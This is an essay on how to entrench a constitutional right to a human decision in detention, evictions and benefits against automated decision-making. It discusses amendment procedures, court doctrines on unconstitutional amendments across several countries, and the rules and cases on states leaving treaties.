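### Does a hard procedure prevent amendments?

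In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), the political scientist Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of the 50 American states and some thirty countries. For each, he divided the number of amendments by the years in force and scored the difficulty of the amendment procedure, adding points for every step, such as a second vote or a referendum. Constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments per year. Longer constitutions had more, as one would expect, since they contain more details that go out of date.

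In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argued that countries differ in their amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether people should amend a constitution at all. They measured this culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, and found that it predicted new amendments better than the formal rules did. They also found that the indices scholars use to measure how hard constitutions are to amend often disagree about which ones are rigid.

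Germany and Japan fit their argument. Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times since 1949, although each amendment needs two thirds of both chambers. Japan requires the same majorities and a referendum, and it did not amend its 1947 constitution in the first 75 years. The referendum may account for some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

A country's past amendment rate is only a rough measure of its attitudes, though, because it also reflects anything else that stays the same from one constitution to the next, such as a party system that makes broad coalitions easy. Drafters may also choose an easy procedure because their country expects to amend often, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rule from that of the culture.

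Both studies have a more basic limitation for someone who wants to protect one clause. Most amendments adjust things like the powers of regions, the budget procedure or the voting age, often with support from several parties, rather than taking away a right. Germany's long list of amendments is therefore weak evidence of how easily a government could repeal a right that the opposition wanted to keep. A high threshold matters most in contested cases, and counts of all amendments are a poor guide to those.

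### The life of a clause and the life of a constitution

A clause can disappear because lawmakers repeal it or because the whole constitution falls. The United States has one of the world's hardest amendment procedures, and its constitution has lasted since 1789. Yet the country banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933, after Prohibition had lost its public support.

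In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied how long whole constitutions last. They followed more than 900 constitutions adopted since 1789 until each was replaced or suspended, and estimated how features of the text and its surroundings changed the yearly risk of either. They put a constitution's life expectancy at about 19 years. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, as did more detailed ones and those whose drafting had involved more of society. They argue that ease of amendment helps because people who cannot adapt a constitution to new circumstances eventually replace it.

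The American constitution is an exception. Lutz suggested that old, rarely amended constitutions survive because judges usually adapt them through new interpretations. A right to a human decision that nobody can amend will therefore depend more on the judges who decide what counts as authority, time and information.

A right may not be safer in a flexible constitution, since such a constitution lasts partly because majorities can remove clauses they no longer want. The drafter has to weigh the risk that the clause will be repealed against the risk that the whole constitution will be replaced.

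#### Repeal

A simple calculation shows how much a second or third veto can add. Suppose that in every electoral cycle a repeal attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding in any one body, such as a chamber of parliament, a set of regional assemblies or the electorate in a referendum. If k bodies must all agree and they decide independently, repeal succeeds in a given cycle with probability 0.3^k. The probability that the clause survives ten cycles is

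(1 − 0.3^k)^10.

If each body independently has a 30% chance of approving repeal in each cycle, a clause that one body can repeal has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of surviving ten cycles, or about forty years. The chance rises to 39% if two bodies must approve repeal and 76% if three must. Adding a body can also protect the clause more than raising the threshold in an existing one. If a supermajority requirement halved the chance of repeal in a single body to 15%, the clause would have only a 20% chance of surviving ten cycles.

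These results depend on the bodies deciding independently. If one party controls all three, the chance of repeal goes back to 30% per cycle and the chance that the clause survives ten cycles falls back to 3%. If one party controls all three in only a quarter of the cycles, and they are independent in the rest, the chance of repeal is about 9.5% per cycle and the clause survives the same period only 37% of the time. Two chambers elected on the same day from the same party lists therefore add much less protection than two independent chambers would. Regional assemblies elected at different times, or a referendum, are more likely to disagree with the government.

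The 30% figure is invented, and the real chance would vary with public opinion. The calculation also ignores governments that defeat a clause without amending it.

#### Replacement

Suppose next that the constitution has a life expectancy of 19 years and the same risk of falling in every year. It then has about a 12% chance of lasting forty years. A clause protected by three independent bodies would survive the whole period 9% of the time, unless the next constitution kept it. If dropping one of the three bodies doubled the constitution's life expectancy to 38 years, the clause's chance would rise to about 14%. The data don't show that one more veto halves a constitution's life, so this is only an example of how a harder procedure could backfire.

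Drafters can avoid much of this problem by protecting a few clauses more strongly than the rest. South Africa requires 75% of the National Assembly to change its founding values. It requires two thirds to change the bill of rights or most other provisions, though changes to those other provisions don't always need the provinces' approval. If the hardest procedure covers only the right to a human decision and a few similar clauses, people can still update everything else and have less reason to replace the constitution. New constitutions also often copy rights from the ones they replace, especially rights the public knows and uses.

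### The objection that a lock binds later generations

In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most living adults would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that no constitution should last longer than that without new consent. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton later estimated the life expectancy of a constitution and, by coincidence, arrived at the same figure.

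The objection is especially strong against a right to a human decision, because nobody who drafts one today can foresee the software of 2070. Entrenching a clause also gives power to whoever can block its repeal. In the United States, 13 states with less than 5% of the population could block an amendment. Officials whose posts are protected by a right to a human decision might fight to keep it even after most claimants had come to prefer a machine.

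Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, that frequent renewal would make government unstable, and that people who leave a law in place tacitly consent to it. The last point is weak if repeal needs 67 votes out of 100, because the law can then stay in place even when 60 members want to repeal it.

Another common reply compares a constitution to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The philosopher Jon Elster helped popularize the comparison, but he later doubted it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) because people who write constitutions mostly bind others rather than themselves.

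The most convincing reply, which the political theorist Stephen Holmes made in the 1980s, is that some rules keep later majorities able to govern themselves. A rule that protects elections, for example, limits today's majority to preserve the power of tomorrow's. If the leverage argument is right, reserving detention decisions for human beings works in a similar way. A country that wrongly keeps the rule puts up with slower and perhaps less accurate decisions until it can gather the votes to change it. One reason to make repeal slow is that a mistaken repeal is much harder to correct. The country's rulers may no longer need officials who could refuse, and a later majority may then have no way to restore the rule.

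This reply is much stronger for detention than for benefits. Someone who doubts the leverage argument, or thinks it matters only where the state uses force, has good reason to want an easier amendment procedure for the rest of the clause.

One way to reduce the burden on later generations is a sunset, under which the clause expires unless parliament renews it. That suits a temporary tax but not this right, because a hostile government could end the right by doing nothing. A scheduled review avoids that problem if the clause stays in force whatever the review concludes. Fourteen American states ask their voters at fixed intervals, usually every ten or twenty years, whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. Voters usually say no, as New Yorkers did in 2017 by more than four to one, but the vote gives each generation a chance to reopen the matter.

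Another way is to let parliament strengthen the right by ordinary law and require the hard procedure only for weakening it. The sample clause could then end with two more paragraphs:

> 6. Parliament may amend or repeal this article only by a bill that deals with nothing else. Two thirds of the members of each chamber must pass the bill. After the next general election, two thirds of the members of each new chamber must pass the same text. This procedure also applies to any change to this paragraph.
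>
> 7. Parliament may by ordinary law extend this article to further decisions. Every fifteen years an independent commission must report on how the article has worked, and parliament must debate the report. The article remains in force unless parliament amends it under paragraph 6.

Requiring the same text to be passed twice prevents the problem that PASOK complained about in Greece. Like section 7A in New South Wales, paragraph 6 can be amended only by the procedure it sets out. A drafter who accepts weaker protection for benefits could let ordinary majorities before and after an election amend that item alone. Where one party is likely to control both chambers for long periods, paragraph 6 should also require a referendum or the consent of the regions, since two chambers under the same leadership count as one in the survival calculation.

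Under paragraph 7, parliament can later remove decisions that it added by ordinary law, but it cannot change the original list in that way. If a government ignores the review or fills the commission with its supporters, the article stays the same.

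## Courts that strike down constitutional amendments

A government that wins two thirds of both chambers before and after an election can repeal the sample clause under its paragraph 6. In some countries, courts could still strike down the repeal, even if parliament followed the correct procedure. Courts have struck down amendments either by enforcing a clause that the constitution puts beyond amendment, or by holding that the power to amend has limits that no article states. They need such a ground because an amendment has the same rank as the rest of the constitution.

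### Germany's unamendable clause

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democracy with separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies, all bound by law. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, connect the clause with the experience of the Weimar Republic. In March 1933 the Reichstag used the two-thirds procedure for constitutional amendments to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own.

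In March 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the clause to a 1998 amendment to the article on the privacy of the home, which let police bug homes when investigating serious crimes. The judges held that Article 79(3) protects the principle of dignity, not every right in full, so parliament could restrict the privacy of the home if it respected dignity. They also held that dignity includes a core of private life, such as intimate talk within a family, that the state may never enter. The amendment did not mention this core, but the majority upheld it by reading it together with Article 1 to allow only surveillance that stayed out of the core. They found much of the implementing statute unconstitutional, partly because it did not require officers to stop listening when a conversation became intimate.

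Two of the eight judges dissented, arguing that the amendment itself violated Article 79(3) and that reading it generously defeated the purpose of the clause. The court has not yet struck down an amendment. Its Czech counterpart did so in 2009 under a similar clause, annulling a one-off constitutional act that cut short the lower house's term. An unamendable clause also needs a court willing to enforce it. France's constitution forbids any change to the republican form of government, but its Constitutional Council held in 2003 that it had no power to review amendments.

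### Limits that judges found in India and Colombia

India's constitution puts no provision beyond amendment. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land reform laws that threatened its property, and the amendments that shielded such laws from the courts. Seven of the thirteen Supreme Court judges who heard the case accepted a limit on parliament's power to amend the constitution.

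The court overruled an earlier decision that parliament could not take away fundamental rights by amendment, and accepted that parliament could amend any article. But the majority held that "amending" a constitution presupposes that the old one survives, so parliament may not destroy the constitution's basic structure. They applied this limit to one of the amendments, which protected laws that redistributed property. They upheld most of it but struck down the part that barred courts from asking whether a law really served that purpose.

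*Why Supreme Court threw out Basic structure doctrine in BBI case*, an explainer in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, traces the basic structure doctrine to the German scholar Dieter Conrad. India's judges never agreed on a complete list of basic features, but those they have recognised include democracy, secularism, federalism, judicial review and the independence of the courts.

In 1975 a court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament for campaign offences, and parliament passed an amendment with a clause that put her election beyond the courts. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down that clause during the Emergency, when the government was holding many opponents without trial, though it upheld her election on other grounds. In 1980 it also struck down a clause that barred courts from questioning constitutional amendments.

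Colombia's Constitutional Court had a harder starting point, because the constitution lets it review amendments only for errors of procedure. In 2003 the court reasoned that a body commits such an error when it exceeds its powers. The constitution allows Congress to reform it but does not mention replacing it, so the court must check whether a reform is really a replacement. Judges do this by identifying a principle that defines the constitution, showing from several of its articles that the principle is essential, and asking whether the amendment replaces it with something opposed to it.

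Under this replacement doctrine, the court allowed President Álvaro Uribe a second term in 2005 but blocked a referendum on a third in February 2010. The constitution spaces out appointments to bodies such as the central bank so that no president chooses most of the people who check the government. The judges found that twelve years in office would undo that arrangement. They also found serious irregularities in the campaign for the referendum. Uribe was very popular, but he accepted the ruling and left office that August, so the doctrine faced a much easier test than if he had defied the court.

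### Roznai's case that the amending power is delegated

The Israeli legal scholar Yaniv Roznai offers a general defence of limits on constitutional amendment in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (2017) and in a book published the same year. He distinguishes the people's power to make a constitution from the power to amend it, which the constitution gives to a parliament or some other body. Roznai argues that this body is like an agent whose authority comes only from the constitution, so using that authority to destroy the constitution would destroy its source. He concludes that limits on amendment exist whether or not the text states them.

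On this view, an unamendable clause binds parliament, but the people remain free to make a new constitution. Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law allows for this by providing that the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Roznai also thinks courts should be stricter with amendments that a bare parliamentary majority can pass, and more cautious about striking down those that involve wide deliberation and a popular vote, because these are closer to a decision of the people themselves.

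Stone, in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, replies that this form of argument cannot fully justify the doctrine as Roznai develops it. Roznai's premise does not establish the power that courts claim. Delegation can show that parliament's authority has limits, but not what those limits are or that judges should decide them. Judges are also agents of the constitution, and they were not given the power to rewrite it.

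If a court misreads an ordinary right, the public can normally correct it by amending the constitution. The democratic objection, which Landau (2013) makes in *Should the Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments Doctrine be Part of the Canon?*, is that the doctrine cuts off this last resort against an over-active court. Roznai's answer that the people can still make a new constitution is correct in principle, but a country would have to reopen everything over one disagreement with its judges.

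Judges may also have an interest in the result. In 2015 India's Supreme Court struck down an amendment that would have given politicians and lay members a part in choosing judges. Judicial independence was at stake, and the judges argued that it was part of the basic structure, but their ruling also kept them in control of appointments.

### Dixon and Landau's narrower test

Rosalind Dixon and David Landau's *Transnational Constitutionalism and a Limited Doctrine of Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (2015) proposes a compromise in which courts strike down only amendments that seriously threaten democracy, such as by making it much harder to vote out a government or removing the checks on it. The paper recommends that judges consider an amendment together with others passed around the same time, since each may seem harmless alone. It also recommends comparing the change with the constitutions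 of other democracies, so that judges don't mistake a local habit for a universal principle.

The test would have allowed a third presidential term in some countries and not in others, which is sensible because much depends on how strong the other checks are. But it relies on judges to decide when democracy is in danger. Comparing a country's rules with those of other countries can also mislead, because a government can build an oppressive system from rules that are each ordinary in some country.

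Courts that borrow a narrow test do not always apply it narrowly. Chile's Constitutional Tribunal cited the article on 30 December 2020 when it struck down a temporary constitutional amendment, according to Florida State University College of Law's *Professor Landau's Scholarship Cited*. The amendment let people withdraw part of their pension savings during the pandemic. Whatever its economic merits, the amendment is hard to see as an attack on democracy.

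Israel's Supreme Court came closer to what Dixon and Landau had in mind. Israel has no single constitution. Its Basic Laws serve as one, and its parliament, the Knesset, can change most of them by an ordinary majority. In July 2023, after the opposition walked out, the governing coalition voted 64 to 0 to amend a Basic Law so that courts could no longer review whether decisions by the government and its ministers were reasonable. The court struck down the amendment on 1 January 2024 by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen judges accepted that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, where a change would deny Israel's character as a Jewish and democratic state.

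The ruling succeeded in that the government did not defy it, and Roznai's reasoning supports strict review where 64 votes can change the constitution. But the case for the ruling has weaknesses. The amendment concerned the court's own powers, no text authorised the judges to review Basic Laws in this way, and two of the eight judges in the majority had already retired and were completing pending judgments. In March 2025 the Knesset passed a further amendment, to take effect after the next election, that gave politicians more influence over the choice of judges. Even after a court strikes down one amendment, politicians may help choose the judges who review the next.

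### Courts that helped presidents stay in office

The Honduran constitution limited presidents to one term, and Article 374 forbade amending that limit. In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court set the limit aside, ruling that it violated freedom of expression and the right to take part in politics. Congress had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges in December 2012, while Juan Orlando Hernández was its president, and had chosen their replacements. By 2015 Hernández was president of the country. He ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

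Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, asked voters to lift his term limit, and they narrowly refused in February 2016. The Constitutional Tribunal lifted it anyway in November 2017, holding that the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to stand for election, outranked the limit. Morales stood again in 2019 and resigned that November amid protests over the count. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021 that indefinite re-election is not a human right. Bolivia's tribunal accepted this in December 2023, six years after it had lifted the limit.

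Both courts set aside part of the original constitution, not an amendment, by appealing to principles they ranked above it. The same reasoning lets a court strike down an amendment. Friendly judges could use it to set aside the sample clause without any vote in parliament. For example, they might hold that waiting for an official violates a claimant's right to a decision within a reasonable time. Making the clause unamendable would not prevent this and could make it worse, because parliament could not then restore the clause in clearer words.

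### Kenya's retreat from the doctrine

In 2020 President Uhuru Kenyatta and his former rival Raila Odinga backed a bill from their Building Bridges Initiative (BBI) to make more than seventy changes to Kenya's 2010 constitution. In 2021 the High Court blocked it, holding that the constitution had a basic structure, which the people could change only through civic education, public participation, a constituent assembly and a referendum. The Court of Appeal agreed by six judges to one that the basic structure doctrine applied, and by five to two that it limited the power to amend the constitution, according to The Elephant's *BBI Appeal* (2021).

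On 31 March 2022 the Supreme Court reversed them on this point. According to The Standard, Justice William Ouko held that limits on amendment must be "sufficiently specific and unambiguous". The bill still failed. Ombati lists the other holdings, including that a president cannot start an amendment through the procedure reserved for popular initiatives, and that one part of the bill had gone forward without public participation.

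The judges had less need of the doctrine because Kenya's constitution already makes its most important provisions harder to amend than the rest. Changing the bill of rights, the independence of the courts or the president's term requires a referendum. Bhatia (2022) argues in *Basic Structure and Tiered Amendment Processes* that such tiers shift some of the work of protecting the constitution from judges to the people, "which is how it should be". He leaves open whether the doctrine could still have a more limited, procedural role.

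Kenya's example is fairly encouraging for someone drafting a right to a human decision, because all three courts enforced the written amendment procedure even though they disagreed about unwritten limits. A court that would hesitate to treat the right as part of the basic structure might readily strike down a repeal that skipped the second vote or covered two subjects in one bill.

### Pakistan's amendments to the courts themselves

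A court can protect a constitution only while it remains independent. Article 239 of Pakistan's constitution bars courts from questioning a constitutional amendment on any ground. In 2015 most judges of the Supreme Court nevertheless accepted that they could review amendments, although the court upheld the one before it, which allowed military trials of civilians accused of terrorism. In 2025 parliament took the power to decide such cases away from the Supreme Court.

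The 26th Amendment, of October 2024, let politicians choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges. It also added members to the commission that nominates judges, so judges no longer had a majority on it. Opponents wanted all the Supreme Court's judges to hear their challenges, and in October 2024 a committee of the court directed that they do so. Dawn reported that in September 2025 the court's registrar, who accepts or rejects filings, returned a petition to enforce that direction.

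Pakistan's cabinet, Senate and National Assembly approved the 27th Amendment between 8 and 12 November 2025, and the president signed it the next day. The government lacked a two-thirds majority in the Senate and relied on independents and defectors to reach it, according to the lawyer Zainab Malik's *Shifting the Scales* (2025). The amendment created a Federal Constitutional Court with exclusive power over constitutional questions and fundamental rights. The president appointed its first chief justice and judges on the prime minister's advice. Pending constitutional cases moved to the new court, and its rulings bind the Supreme Court. High Court judges who refuse a transfer now face disciplinary proceedings, according to the International Commission of Jurists, a worldwide body of judges and lawyers, in its statement *Pakistan* (2025).

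Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest. Four Islamabad High Court judges tried to petition the Supreme Court against the amendment, but its registrar turned them away, according to Nukta's *Pakistan judges blocked from filing petition against constitutional overhaul*. The Lahore Bar Association then submitted a petition arguing, as Roznai does, that parliament is created by the constitution and may not destroy its basic features, including the independence of judges. The petition added that the new Federal Constitutional Court could not hear the case because its judges owed their posts to the amendment. The registrar's office returned this petition too, without a written order the association could appeal, Hasnaat Malik (2026) reported in May in *SC returns 27th Amendment plea*. In August the office refused another petition, from a former judge, and said that such cases belonged in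 the Federal Constitutional Court, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *SC Registrar’s Office returns petition challenging 27th Constitutional Amendment*.

The courts therefore never considered the doctrine. The Supreme Court will not take the case, and the judges on the court that will take it would lose their jobs if the challenge succeeded.

The government said the new court would relieve a Supreme Court with a backlog of more than 56,000 cases. It also complained that judges had interfered in politics. In *New report finds effective "judicial capture" in Pakistan* (2026), the International Commission of Jurists concedes that the courts had overstepped and that judicial appointments had lacked transparency. But the commission concludes in the report, published on 18 November, that the two amendments put the highest courts under executive control without solving these problems.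 Malik (2026) reported in *Bilawal's speech raises more questions about FCC* that by then even Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, whose party had voted for the 27th Amendment, was saying it had passed by "brute majority". One lawyer told the paper that repairing the damage would take decades even after a repeal.

### Would a court save the sample clause?

Suppose the sample clause has been in force for ten years, a government repeals it by the procedure in paragraph 6, and an association of benefit claimants asks the constitutional court to strike down the repeal.

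Under the Indian approach, the association would have to show that the clause is part of the constitution's basic structure. The government would reply that the country had a functioning constitution before the clause was added and will still have one after its repeal. In Colombia, the claimants would have to show that removing the clause would replace the constitution with a different one. Claimants are likely to lose both arguments if they rely on a recent right alone.

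A right to a human decision is more likely to survive repeal if judges see it as new wording for an old principle. In 1976 India's parliament added the word "secular" to the preamble of the constitution, but judges had already counted secularism among its basic features in 1973. A court could likewise say that the rule on detention expresses personal liberty, which the constitution protected from the start. The rule on benefits is harder to connect to an old principle, since many democracies have never guaranteed benefits in their constitutions.

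Dixon and Landau's test divides the clause in the same place. A government that could detain its opponents without any official's agreement would be harder to remove, so repealing the protection against automated detention threatens democracy. It is harder to show that allowing automated benefit cuts does so. Comparison with other countries also weakens the claimants' case. Almost no constitution contains a right to a human decision, so a judge who asks whether democracies need one will find many democracies without it.

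The rule that judges must be human has a much better claim to be a basic feature. Constitutions rarely state it, because their drafters never imagined anything else, but they give judges oaths, retirement ages, salaries and protection from dismissal, which make sense only for people. Most lists of basic features include the independence of the courts, and software cannot be independent as a judge can, because whoever controls its training and updates can change how it decides every case at once, without persuading, bribing or dismissing anyone. Every established democracy also has human judges, which strengthens the claim.

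That argument has limits. If a government proposed software controlled by an independent commission, a court would have to explain why that was worse than judges chosen by politicians. Critics would also say that the judges were protecting their own profession, as critics of India's 2015 ruling did. Still, this is the part of the right that a court could defend without inventing new doctrine. It covers detention where the constitution requires a judge's approval, as Germany's does, and evictions where the law requires a court order, but not officials' decisions to stop benefits.

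In Germany, Article 79(3) would protect the principle of dignity but not the clause guaranteeing a human decision. The claimants might do better to accept the repeal and challenge the later statute that lets software detain people or stop their payments. The Federal Constitutional Court has long held that the state may not treat a person as a mere object, and the claimants could argue that detention without any human judgment does so. In 2004, the court similarly upheld a constitutional amendment but struck down much of the statute implementing it.

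It would be a mistake for drafters to respond by declaring the whole clause unamendable. If parliament adds the declaration by amendment, a later parliament that uses the same procedure has the same authority and can claim to remove it. If the declaration does hold, nobody can correct a badly chosen list of decisions. A better course is to state the connection with older principles, and to give judges a procedural question they can answer without any theory of basic structure:

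> 8. Paragraph 1(a) gives effect to personal liberty and the independence of the courts. Only a human being may be a judge. Any voter may ask the constitutional court whether a change to this article complied with paragraph 6, and the judges who held office when the bill entered parliament must decide the case.

The last words respond to Pakistan by stopping a government from putting the repeal and a new court into one package and letting the new judges rule on both. A government could still change the court first and introduce the repeal a year later, and Pakistan's coalition was patient enough to amend the judicial system twice in thirteen months. Extending the procedure in paragraph 6 to the articles on the court's membership and powers would make this route much slower, since the government would have to win an election between the two votes.

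## Treaties as a lock, and how states leave them

A government that can appoint its own constitutional court, as Pakistan's did in 2025, has little to fear from domestic judges when it repeals a right. Under a treaty, it also answers to people it cannot appoint. If a country has promised other states that a person will decide on detention, eviction and subsistence benefits, its government can still be in breach after repealing the sample clause, because a state may not use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

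The most valuable thing a treaty can provide is an outside court. Someone who has lost in every Turkish court can go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has one judge for each of its 46 member states. Its judgments bind the state that loses, and no single government can choose all its judges. Few treaties provide such a court. Under most UN human rights treaties, a person can at best complain to a committee of experts, whose opinions do not bind the state.

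Other governments may also react by withholding trade or aid. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the American legal scholar Laurence Helfer doubted that they do so often, since sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them and each government would rather let another act. The United States had threatened by law to impose trade sanctions on countries that ignored international limits on whaling, but it had never done so, partly because it had more important business with Russia and Japan. Foreign governments have even less reason to act when a state uses software to stop its own citizens' benefits.

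A state that leaves a treaty also risks its reputation, because others may hesitate to make agreements with it. Helfer expected one lawful exit to do little harm if the state gives proper notice, explains itself and seldom leaves treaties. Leaving many treaties does more harm, as does leaving one after taking its benefits. A government that wants to escape a single promise can therefore often do so with little harm to its reputation. But it has to act in public, which gives its opponents a date and a document to organise against that they would not have if it broke the treaty secretly.

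### The rules for leaving

Denunciation is a state's formal withdrawal from a treaty. Most treaties have a clause that allows it, and a state that follows the clause can leave without anyone's consent. Helfer found that the most common kind of clause requires advance notice and that very few require reasons. Notices are usually letters of two or three paragraphs.

| Treaty | How a state may leave |
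|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights | Six months' notice, after at least five years as a party |
| Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC) | One year's notice |
| Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 | Six months' notice with reasons, but not while the state is at war |
| EU treaties | Two years' notice, unless a withdrawal agreement or an extension changes the date |
| Framework Convention on AI | Three to four months' notice |
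| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | No clause |

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, agreed in 1969, sets out the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must then give at least twelve months' notice. A state cannot leave only part of a treaty unless the treaty allows it. Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect.

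Under Article 70, leaving a treaty ends a state's future duties but not the ones it has already incurred. Suppose a government gives a year's notice in January that it is leaving a treaty on human decisions. If software alone stops a woman's benefit in June, the state has breached the treaty and still owes her a remedy after it leaves. If this happens instead the following February, she has no claim under the treaty.

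### A covenant that states may not leave

On 21 August 1997 a group of UN human rights experts passed a resolution criticising North Korea. Two days later its foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects rights such as personal liberty and fair trials. In the United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997), UN lawyers argued that the drafters had left out an exit clause on purpose, since a protocol negotiated alongside the covenant has one, and that a human rights treaty, unlike an alliance or a trade deal, is not temporary by nature. They concluded that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed.

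The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)* reached the same conclusion. The committee, which monitors the covenant, added that the rights "belong to the people living in the territory", so a government cannot take them away by leaving. *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR* (Evatt, 1998), by Elizabeth Evatt, who was then on the committee, describes an earlier case in which the Netherlands considered leaving the covenant after the committee ruled against Dutch social security laws. The government's lawyers advised that it could not leave, and it stayed.

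The Dutch case is better evidence that the rule works, because that government asked for legal advice and followed it. A ban on leaving does not stop a state from breaking the treaty. North Korea is still a party, according to NK Footprints' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR)*, but this has done little for its prisoners. When it tried to leave, it was nearly ten years late with a report to the committee and had ignored repeated reminders.

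The covenant could still help someone defending human decisions. Article 9 requires the authorities to bring anyone arrested on a criminal charge promptly before a judge or similar officer, and lets every detainee ask a court to rule on whether the detention is lawful. Like most constitutions, the covenant was written on the assumption that judges are human, so it arguably already forbids a state to leave criminal detention entirely to software. But individuals can complain to the committee only if their country has accepted the separate protocol, and a state may leave that on three months' notice. Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago both left in the late 1990s, in disputes over the death penalty. A government can therefore end its citizens' access to the complaints process while remaining permanently bound by the covenant.

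### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21. After 1975, a state left a treaty every ten days on average. But of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost any members. Helfer inferred that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their parties, which then leave in groups. Old treaties lost members more often than new ones, which suggests that some exits only end outdated commitments.

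A later study, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, found over 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. States left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than those that protect people from physical abuse. The states most prone to leaving included Canada and Sweden, neither of which is hostile to international law. Exits from international organisations have not become more common either, according to Good Authority's *Good to know*, which reports 488 between 1914 and 2022.

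These numbers are reassuring about treaties in general, but they have the same weakness as counts of constitutional amendments. Helfer's total counts both governments that replaced an old shipping convention with a new one and governments that wanted to escape a court. It also omits threats to leave and notices that a state revoked in time. A state may also stay in a treaty because it can break it without consequences. Exits are therefore a poor measure of how well a treaty protects people, and the cases in which a government badly wanted to leave are more informative.

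### What happened when governments wanted to leave

**Russia.** On 15 March 2022, three weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it was leaving the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. The other members expelled it the next day, and it ceased to be a party to the convention on 16 September 2022. The Strasbourg court can still judge what Russia did before that date, and in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine. Russia had already passed a law against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. It was still bound by those judgments, but no one could make it comply. Expulsion was the strongest reaction available to the other members, and it took away the right of people in Russia to complain to the court about anything the state did to them later.

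In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared a Russian attack. All five are democracies, and their parliaments approved the exits by large majorities, 157 to 18 in Finland. The treaty delays a state's exit until the end of any war it is fighting, so Ukraine could not leave. It announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Other states objected, but none of the five that left faced serious consequences.

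This is a worrying precedent for a treaty on human decisions. A government could argue that its rivals' armed forces and police now act at machine speed and that it can no longer risk waiting for an official to decide. If the public agreed, requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament would not stop the government from leaving the treaty. The argument is much more plausible for weapons than for evictions, which is another reason to keep the use of lethal force in a separate clause.

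**Hungary.** In April 2025 Viktor Orbán's government received the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, despite an ICC warrant for his arrest, and announced that Hungary would leave the court. Parliament approved the exit by 134 votes out of 199, which would have narrowly met a two-thirds requirement, though none applied. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2025) records that Hungary gave notice on 2 June 2025, so the exit would take effect a year later. According to the Assembly of States Parties, which represents the court's member states, its president expressed regret and hoped for "just a brief pause".

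In spring 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out. The new government ordered a bill to reverse the country's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court (XpatLoop, *New Gov't Reversing Hungary's Withdrawal from International Criminal Court*, 2026), and parliament passed it by 133 votes to 37 (DT Next, *Hungary's parliament votes to remain member of International Criminal Court*). Hungary revoked its notice on 29 May (United Nations, *Hungary*, 2026), four days before the exit would have taken effect, and it remains a member. If the notice period had been six months, as in the European Convention on Human Rights, Hungary would have left before the election.

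In March 2018, President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice that the Philippines would leave the ICC, weeks after the court's prosecutor began examining killings in his war on drugs. The exit took effect on 17 March 2019. The Rome Statute, like Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, preserves duties that arose before a state's exit, and in 2021 the judges authorised an investigation of killings up to 16 March 2019. Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague. That October the judges rejected his argument that the withdrawal had ended their power to try him.

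Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., at first refused to cooperate with the court. Duterte was in The Hague because Marcos had since fallen out with the Duterte family. Duties that survive withdrawal let a later government act against the people who broke a treaty, but only if it wants to. Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból, mert szerinte az ICC "földrajzilag elfogult"* (2026) reports that Venezuela, whose officials the ICC has been investigating, announced in July 2026 that it was leaving. The Philippine example suggests that leaving will not protect those officials permanently.

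### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel, as Eunews (2024) reported.

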